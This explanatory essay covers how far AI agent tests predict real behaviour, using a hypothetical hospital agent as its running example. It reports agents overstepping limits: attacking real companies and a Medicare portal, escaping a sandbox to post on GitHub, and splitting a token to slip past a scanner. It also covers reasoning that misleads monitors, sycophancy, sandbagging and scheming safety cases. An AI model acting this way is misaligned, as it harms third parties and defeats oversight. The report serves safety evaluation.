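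Both findings can be correct. Most of the 54,218 tasks presumably had a permitted solution, while AISI studied what the model does when the permitted routes seem to have failed. For routine maintenance, the larger simulation is probably the better guide. But the hospital wants its agent for emergencies, when the usual route has often just failed, so it should give AISI's result more weight. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

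Customers should expect a rate below 29.2%, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The classifiers might not help the hospital much, because they are meant to detect hacking, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder uses the same commands as in its ordinary work.

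### Live internet and real people

AISI had seen similar behaviour two months earlier, in tests that used the real internet instead of a simulated one. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on two practice networks. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had again switched off the classifiers. On 28 July 2026, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

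In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model that never overstepped in nine runs could still have a failure rate as high as 28%.

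The runs were not independent either, because the open internet connection let agents influence one another's tests. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI had relied on alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, rather than trying to isolate the agents from the outside world, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI accepts that it made this judgement for earlier models and should have revisited it sooner. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, though others overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

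The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He has a point about the test design, but AISI, which tests such models professionally, had not anticipated the extent or severity of what the agents did. If expert testers can misjudge an agent this badly, a hospital's managers should not rely on their own sense of what an agent would never do.

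AISI's runs show that such behaviour is possible, but the models it tested are not sold in that configuration, and AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, including in ordinary use. The runs also offer a rough check on simulations. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of AISI's live runs and in 82% of Anthropic's simulated runs, which partly reproduced the same incident. The tasks and scoring differed, so dividing simulated rates by four would not reliably predict live rates, but the comparison fits Anthropic's suspicion that its auditor inflates simulated rates.

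### Tests that were supposed to be sealed

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet, although Anthropic believed they were offline and the models had been told so in their instructions. An outside partner had built all the exercises, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

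- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the session running, and it broke into a third party's machine.

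The early version of Opus 4.6 caused harm partly because it had no working way to stop. The hospital should test whether its own agent can abandon a repair and hand it to a person.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In these experiments, its researchers edited the logs and reran the models from particular points. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

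Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns of the original log, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was years old made no real difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved reading pages. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The original instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. A sentence doing so would have been easy to add, although Astra's behaviour under AISI's clarified rules suggests that it would not stop every model.

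Anthropic scanned transcripts twice for further incidents. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The second covered about 481 million and found all four known incidents, but no others of similar severity. The known incidents served as positive controls, which makes this negative result more convincing than the first, though both scans could still have missed an unfamiliar kind of incident.

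In July, OpenAI's agents got through the barrier meant to contain them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the real Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, independently investigated the models' alignment. OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning. It now describes its models as powerful, persistent and collaborative.

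CyberScoop reported in August that another organisation besides AISI had disclosed unsanctioned actions by AI models, and that such actions included exploiting real systems on the internet.

### Realism against containment

The obvious remedy is to disconnect the test from the internet. AISI did this for its Zero Energy exercise, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error put both models further inside the network than AISI had intended. Anthropic's configuration error had exposed real companies, but AISI's error affected only what could be concluded from the test, because the network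 was sealed.

Sealing off the test network makes it less realistic. Zero Energy had no real users, no cloud services, no security staff to respond to an attack and none of the old equipment that real organisations accumulate. Such a network leaves out machines like the hospital's old laboratory machine.

The agent may also work out that the network is artificial. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its operators was. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's simulated hacking games, the model correctly stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A model that is reckless only when nothing is at stake might be safe in a hospital. A sealed test cannot easily distinguish it from a model that also says nothing is at stake when something is, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet,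 because in a sealed test the statement is always true.

The hospital's testers would have to make this choice for every connection. If the test network can reach the real drug supplier's ordering system, the agent can handle a shortage as it would in practice, but it might cancel a real order. If the testers replace that system with a program that sends canned replies, no real order is at risk, but they learn less about how the agent deals with suppliers.

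Testers can reduce the conflict but not remove it. AISI is building controls that limit an agent to the parts of the internet it needs, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also check that tasks can be solved by permitted means, and it now wants containment that works even if the model does not limit its own actions. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers, who may have weaker defences than the developer.

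A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another new monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

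Testers can also replay a real incident, so that the model works from genuine records but its actions can't affect anyone. Anthropic gave its models the logs up to the point where an earlier model was about to do harm, and recorded whether they went ahead. Opus 5 held back every time at one such point in the Mythos 5 incident, but almost never did in the internal model's incident. Anthropic warns that these replays test only one step, and that a different model created the history leading up to it.

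### Testing in the place of use

If results depend so much on the setting, the hospital could test the agent in its own setting. Chen (2026) argues for this in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, based on 33,924 games between AI agents. In each game, three agents held different amounts of a resource and together had to contribute enough to reach a target. If they fell short, a rule decided which agent dropped out. Chen changed only this rule and kept the task and the agents the same.

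Changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on which of the seven models was tested. No rule was safe for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents, and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. The wording of the instructions also mattered. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent dropped out 81% of the time when the instructions named it as the one to drop out and 22% when they did not, although the payoffs were identical.

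Chen concludes that each operator should rerun the test procedure in its own trial environment rather than rely on results from another deployment. The operator would approve a rule only if failures stayed below a stated limit, and would repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions, rule or available resources.

The game is very simple, and Chen does not claim that its numbers apply to real systems. Still, the recommendation fits the results from AISI and Anthropic, where a sentence about scope or permission could change what an agent did. The developer with 200 customers would need 200 trial environments and new tests after every update. This would be expensive but probably feasible, because the developer could reuse most of the scenarios and adapt only the machines, permissions and staff instructions for each customer.

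Local testing makes the tests more representative, but realism still conflicts with containment. The more closely a trial environment resembles the hospital, the more an agent could damage in it, and a copy that includes the old laboratory machine may have to be connected to the real machine.

The hospital could let the agent watch the live network and propose commands, while a technician decides whether to carry them out. The setting would be entirely real, and the staff would learn whether the agent proposes anything harmful. They would learn less about what it does during a long repair when nobody checks each step. Most of the accidents in these tests happened under those conditions, and several of Anthropic's runs lasted more than 10 hours.

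Some behaviour can be seen only by letting an agent work by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Tests before release would still be necessary, but no longer central. Its evidence is an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only once the company's own staff were using it under monitoring. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but long-running work on a live network was hard to test in that time.

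## What systems did after passing their tests

The more often tests are wrong, the stronger the case for relying on monitored deployment. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Test scores often seem to overstate usefulness, because tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. An agent that is clumsier in a real hospital than on a test network will probably have more accidents there, even though being less capable also gives it less power to do harm.

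OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two models whose tests did not predict how they behaved in use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained why OpenAI's pre-release checks had not stopped the update.

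The update had generally done well on OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI also had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it.

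None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it now calls wrong.

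Training was part of the cause. OpenAI has a model write replies, rates them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

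OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so a model that had learned to flatter them would tend to do well because of that flaw. A larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The hospital would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by how much the technicians enjoyed working with it, because an agent that always agreed with their diagnosis of a fault might get excellent ratings.

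OpenAI monitored early use of the update for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the measured results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Giving more weight to testers' impressions is probably the most useful change. The sycophancy tests can catch a repeat of this fault, but only a person who is free to look for any kind of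 problem is likely to notice one that nobody has thought to measure.

### A model that kept trying

The second account, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes an unreleased model that can work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

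Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's clearest example comes from an internal evaluation in which the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's own instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it.

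A tester who had stopped that run after 50 minutes would have recorded a negative result. For an agent that keeps trying, the length of a test matters as well as the number of tests. If none of the hospital's 500 simulated emergencies lasted more than 20 minutes, they would provide little evidence about what the agent does in the sixth hour of a repair.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Safeguards that check each action separately can allow every step of such a plan.

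The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Monitors may not always have such clear evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks. It added a monitor that tracked entire sessions and could pause them and alert the user, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It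 restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work against known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the known ones. The model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays, and OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or later sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper confidence bound.

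The severity ratings are also debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model's commands were hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and never ran. If the hospital's agent issued the same command on a records server, doctors could lose access to every patient's file, and the hospital should not rely on a timeout to prevent that.

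### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website containing statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

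The agent had not been released. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company told a parliamentary inquiry that it happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model. The case is therefore an accident during testing and does not show that a model passed its tests and then failed in use. It does show how long such an event can go unnoticed.

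According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, the agent was looking for public data on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. On 19 June, Australian time, it found that it could make the Medicare statistics server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

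OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

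### Why incident reports do not yield a rate

To find out how well tests predict accidents, researchers need the accident rate in use, which is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions when one could have happened. Public incident reports don't provide either number, but a developer can sometimes measure the rate for common misbehaviour, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations.

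The count of known harmful events depends on who looks for them and who tells the public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the company is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. This search may raise the number of known incidents even if the agents behave no worse than before, while a developer that does not search will appear to have a better record. CTech reports that OpenAI acknowledges there is no established standard for what developers should disclose when a model behaves in unintended ways.

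Public collections of incidents have other gaps. According to the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gathers incidents automatically from news sources, so its totals depend partly on what journalists choose to cover. The people who compile these collections also have to decide what counts as an AI incident. One entry in the database lists ChatGPT as the system implicated in a breach that affected applicants to an Australian housing programme. The agency involved responded by restricting the use of unauthorised AI platforms, which suggests that how people used ChatGPT was at least part of the problem.

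The number of occasions is just as hard to establish. Dividing OpenAI's 100 organisations by two billion runs gives one in 20 million, which is an unreliable incident rate because one organisation may have suffered several incidents, the search is still going on, and many of the runs may have had no route to an outside system. The hospital could not use the figure anyway, because few of those runs would have resembled an emergency on its network.

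### Releasing in steps

A developer that controls its own release can collect both numbers by logging every emergency at the first ten hospitals and having someone check what the agent did. A year without harm at those hospitals supports a somewhat larger release, and a second supports a still larger one.

Suppose the agent has had n clean emergencies and will handle m more in the next step. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected number of harmful actions in the next step is at most about:

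3m/n

The developer can keep this number small by never taking a step much larger than the experience gained before it. The table shows a five-year release, assuming no harm occurs and the kinds of emergencies stay the same.

| Year | Hospitals | Emergencies that year | Earlier clean emergencies | Upper bound on failure rate | Harmful actions that year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,500 | 500 (simulated) | 1 in 167 | 9 |
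| 2 | 20 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 6 |
| 3 | 40 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1 in 1,500 | 4 |
| 4 | 80 | 12,000 | 10,500 | 1 in 3,500 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 30,000 | 22,500 | 1 in 7,500 | 4 |

If the developer went straight to 200 hospitals after the simulations, the figure in the last column would be 180. The 500 simulated emergencies are far too few to justify a release that large, but they can justify starting with ten hospitals if those hospitals could tolerate nine harmful actions in total.

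Releasing the agent in steps limits how far it has spread when it first fails, but does not make it safer. Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives only a 1.6% chance of 30,000 emergencies without harm, whether they take one year or ten. With a stepped release, an agent that fails once in 2,000 emergencies has an 89% chance of causing harm in the first two years, when it is in no more than 20 hospitals and the developer can still withdraw it quickly.

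Conservative Bayesian inference can give a firmer guarantee to someone who already has some confidence in a system. With θ again the prior probability of no fault and z the failure rate if there is one, the chance that m more uses are clean after n clean ones is at least the lowest value, over all possible z, of:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)^n]

With θ at 50%, a system that has completed 1,500 uses without failure has at least a 97% chance of completing another 150 without failure, and at least an 83% chance for another 1,500. Without any earlier failure-free uses, the guaranteed chance could be as low as 50%. A short extension of use is therefore much easier to justify than a long one, and each extension completed without failure supports a longer one. With θ at 10%, which is still generous for a language model, the guaranteed chance for another 1,500 uses falls to 48%.

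All of this depends on somebody noticing the failures. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was itself a small first step, but it gave the wrong result because OpenAI was measuring whether users were pleased.

### Where small steps do not help

Gradual release cannot protect against harms that must not happen even once, such as the permanent loss of a hospital's backups. Years without an incident provide little reassurance about something so rare. Ten years without such a loss at 200 hospitals, or 2,000 hospital-years, would put the upper bound on the rate at about one loss per 667 hospital-years. Across 200 hospitals, that would still allow one every three or four years.

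Some harms appear only at large scale. During a drug shortage, ten agents might order extra stock for hospitals without consequences, but 200 agents doing the same could empty a supplier's warehouse. The hospitals in a year-long trial of ten agents would have reported no problems.

A developer cannot release a model's weights in small steps. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model released this way, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring. If the developer first offered the model through its own service and published the weights after a year without incidents, that year would be evidence only about a model with its safeguards in place, whose users knew that the developer could cut them off.

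Frequent updates cause a different problem, because experience with one version may not apply to the next. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, the ten hospitals would have about 300 emergencies between updates. If only the current version's record counted, the upper bound would never fall much below one in 100, however many years the agent had been in use.

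Discarding all the earlier evidence after a minor change would be wasteful, but developers can misjudge which changes are minor. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch. If the hospital developer instead kept each version for a full year, it would also have to delay fixing security flaws that thieves might already know about.

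## Safety cases built on negative results

Before it releases its agent widely, the hospital developer may have 500 clean simulations, a red team that failed to get past the approval rule, and a year's record from ten hospitals. In a safety case, the developer writes down the reasoning about what these results together justify, so that a reviewer can see which claims depend on which tests.

### How a safety case works

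*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal use of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Railways and military aviation also use safety cases, and the UL 4600 standard introduced them for driverless cars.

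Safety cases suit regulators who cannot list the right tests in advance. The rules for nuclear fuel casks specify which accidents every applicant must stage, down to the height of the drop. A regulator who asks for a safety case sets a goal instead, and the operator has to work out which accidents matter and argue that the system will withstand them. This is attractive for AI because there is no agreed list of tests for a general-purpose model, but it also gives developers more freedom to leave out an inconvenient hazard.

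Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. In a common notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, the top claim sits above narrower sub-claims, and the narrowest of these rest directly on evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two kinds of step between levels. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. Each step needs a warrant, a further claim that explains why the step is valid. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step.

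A small safety case for the hospital might look like this:

| Part | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In emergencies, the agent will take no more than one harmful action a year on average |
| Sub-claims | The agent causes harm in fewer than one real emergency in 167, and the hospital has no more than 150 emergencies a year |
| Substitute for the first sub-claim | The agent causes harm in fewer than one simulated emergency in 167 |
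| Warrant for the substitution | The simulated emergencies are a fair sample of the real ones |
| Evidence | 500 simulated emergencies without a harmful action |
| Defeater | The test network lacks the old laboratory machine |

The 500 clean tests support the substitute claim at 95% confidence, but they don't support the warrant. The developer needs other evidence for the warrant, such as a comparison with the hospital's records. It could deal with the defeater by adding a laboratory machine to the test network, or by narrowing the top claim to servers that aren't connected to such a machine. If it does neither, it has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

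### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues illustrate their four kinds of argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or never steals (trustworthiness). It may also be safe if the head of a reliable security service vouches for its safety (deference).

An inability argument is the simplest of the four, because it does not depend on the model's motives or on any safeguard. But the model must be unable to cause the harm even if somebody copies it and removes every restriction, and this must remain true for as long as people use it. Clymer and colleagues describe a model that keeps learning after release. It might not know how to make a biological weapon at first, but could infer the missing steps after hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

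"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates capability tests as a practical and potentially strong basis for arguing that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but expects such arguments to fail as models improve. A model that could automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers would then have to argue that their control measures would prevent a catastrophe, and later that the model is trustworthy or that credible AI advisors judge it safe.

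### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues worked out an inability argument in detail for cyberattacks, which researchers understand comparatively well. They present it as a proof of concept and accept that some of its claims could turn out to be false. It runs from a broad claim down to a test score:

1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
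3. The model cannot help a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
4. The model cannot help a non-expert reach the apprentice's score on two sets of practice exercises.
5. In a particular test setting, the score stayed below the apprentice's level.

The third claim is an example of a risk model, which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. The developer has to test at least the risk models that demand the least sophisticated abilities, because an AI system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder.

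This resembles the severity scale for nuclear fuel casks, but the ranking is less reliable. A model that gets one step in five wrong may be useless to a beginner but still save an expert days of work, because the expert can spot the errors. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that future work should cover attackers who use AI to launch more attacks, as well as those who use it to launch better ones. Some attack methods are secret, so the developer may need a government's help to draw up the list.

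A developer can't test a model on kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. It therefore promises to watch for new kinds after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues argue that this part of the safety case could fail because the damage could happen faster than the developer can respond, or because the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product.

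The proxy tasks in the fourth claim are capture-the-flag games, one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. Evaluators set the threshold by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do without AI. Suppose apprentices score 40% and non-experts 10%. A model that raises non-experts to 25% has helped them, but not enough to cross the threshold.

The developer then has to show that success in the games predicts success against real infrastructure, and that the pass mark separates harmless help from dangerous help. Experiments with people can support both points, although a volunteer may try less hard than a criminal. A developer under commercial pressure may also choose games that its model plays badly, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice.

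People can play the games with the model's help, or the model can play them as an agent, with or without hints from an evaluator. The developer may need both kinds of test, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that hacks better than the attacker could with a chatbot's help.

A low score supports the safety case only if the evaluators drew out enough of the model's ability. To cover the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Even then, a government with a private database of software flaws might train the model better than the evaluators could. The developer can allow for this by lowering the maximum score a model can get and still pass.

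The developer must also rule out sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. Experimenters have since observed it, so ruling it out now requires much more evidence.

The low test score is the most obvious negative result in a safety case, but the case also depends on others. The experts who write the risk models stop when they cannot think of an easier attack, and the evaluators stop improving their methods when they find nothing more that helps. After release, the developer keeps relying on the safety case as long as its monitoring finds no new kind of attack. Each of these results comes from a search that found nothing, so the safety case is only as good as the chance that each search would have found what it was looking for if it was there.

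The argument also depends on two assumptions that Goemans and colleagues make without evidence: that evaluators have considered every relevant feature of the proxy tasks, and that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. They describe uncertainty about whether anything has been missed as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

A developer could hardly use this template for the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, so its developer could not plausibly claim that the model is unable to help a non-expert.

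### Why a confidence figure is hard to justify

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later researchers attach probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of the template with seven components. If the top claim needs all seven to hold, and the doubts about them are independent, the confidence in each component multiplies:

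confidence in the top claim = c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅ × c₆ × c₇

To be 95% confident in the top claim, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the top claim is only 70%. Barrett and colleagues also tried adding up the doubts, a more cautious method that does not assume the components are independent. It gives almost the same requirement, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%.

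A complete safety case would have many more components. If it had 50, each would need about 99.9% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect that level of confidence to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. The template contains several such judgements, including whether a company would withdraw a profitable model.

It is also unclear who should supply the numbers. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training could all make the same mistake. A developer would also rely on AI systems to judge an argument about the safety of AI systems.

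Doubt about a safety argument matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below a limit of one in ten million, and that the risk is one in 10,000 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 200,000, or 50 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. More tests that find no problems would help only if they reduced that chance.

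A developer can be more confident in a claim supported by several arguments, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that the approval rule will prevent mass deletions and 90% confident that it could restore deleted records from backups. If the two doubts are unrelated, the hospital can be 99% confident that no mass deletion will permanently destroy records. Barrett and colleagues note that combining arguments this way might improve their results, but leave open whether anyone could reach the confidence required for catastrophic harms.

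They still recommend estimating confidence. People who have to put a number on each doubt often find ways to improve the case, and the numbers help them decide which doubt to investigate first. These benefits seem a better reason to make the estimate than the final percentage.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming inside the company, even if it had aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two branches:

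- To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act against its overseers without their noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can use to pursue an aim.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both branches hold. DeepMind supported the first branch by drawing on published research, analysing how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions, and comparing the model with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

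For the second branch, DeepMind relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the model did not reliably succeed at the situational-awareness tests. It also did poorly on the two stealth tests that the reviewers considered most informative. Two other stealth tests gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, current models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth.

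The second branch has the same helpful structure as the hospital's approval rule and backups, because it is enough for the model to lack one of the two abilities. If DeepMind were 80% confident that the model lacked stealth and 80% confident that it lacked situational awareness, and the two doubts were independent, it could be 96% confident that the model lacked at least one. But some doubts apply to both sets of tests. If the model held back, or the testers drew out too little of its ability, both low scores would be misleading. If there is a 15% chance of this, the test results cannot justify much more than 85% confidence, however many tests DeepMind runs for each ability.

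### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers examined DeepMind's case, each working about one day a week for three months, and published their findings in April 2026. Barrett led the review, and the team included Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the assurance method they used.

The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm", and related DeepMind work left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs software that billions of people use. The scope matters because a model that can change code for Android phones can do far more damage than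 one that only summarises research papers.

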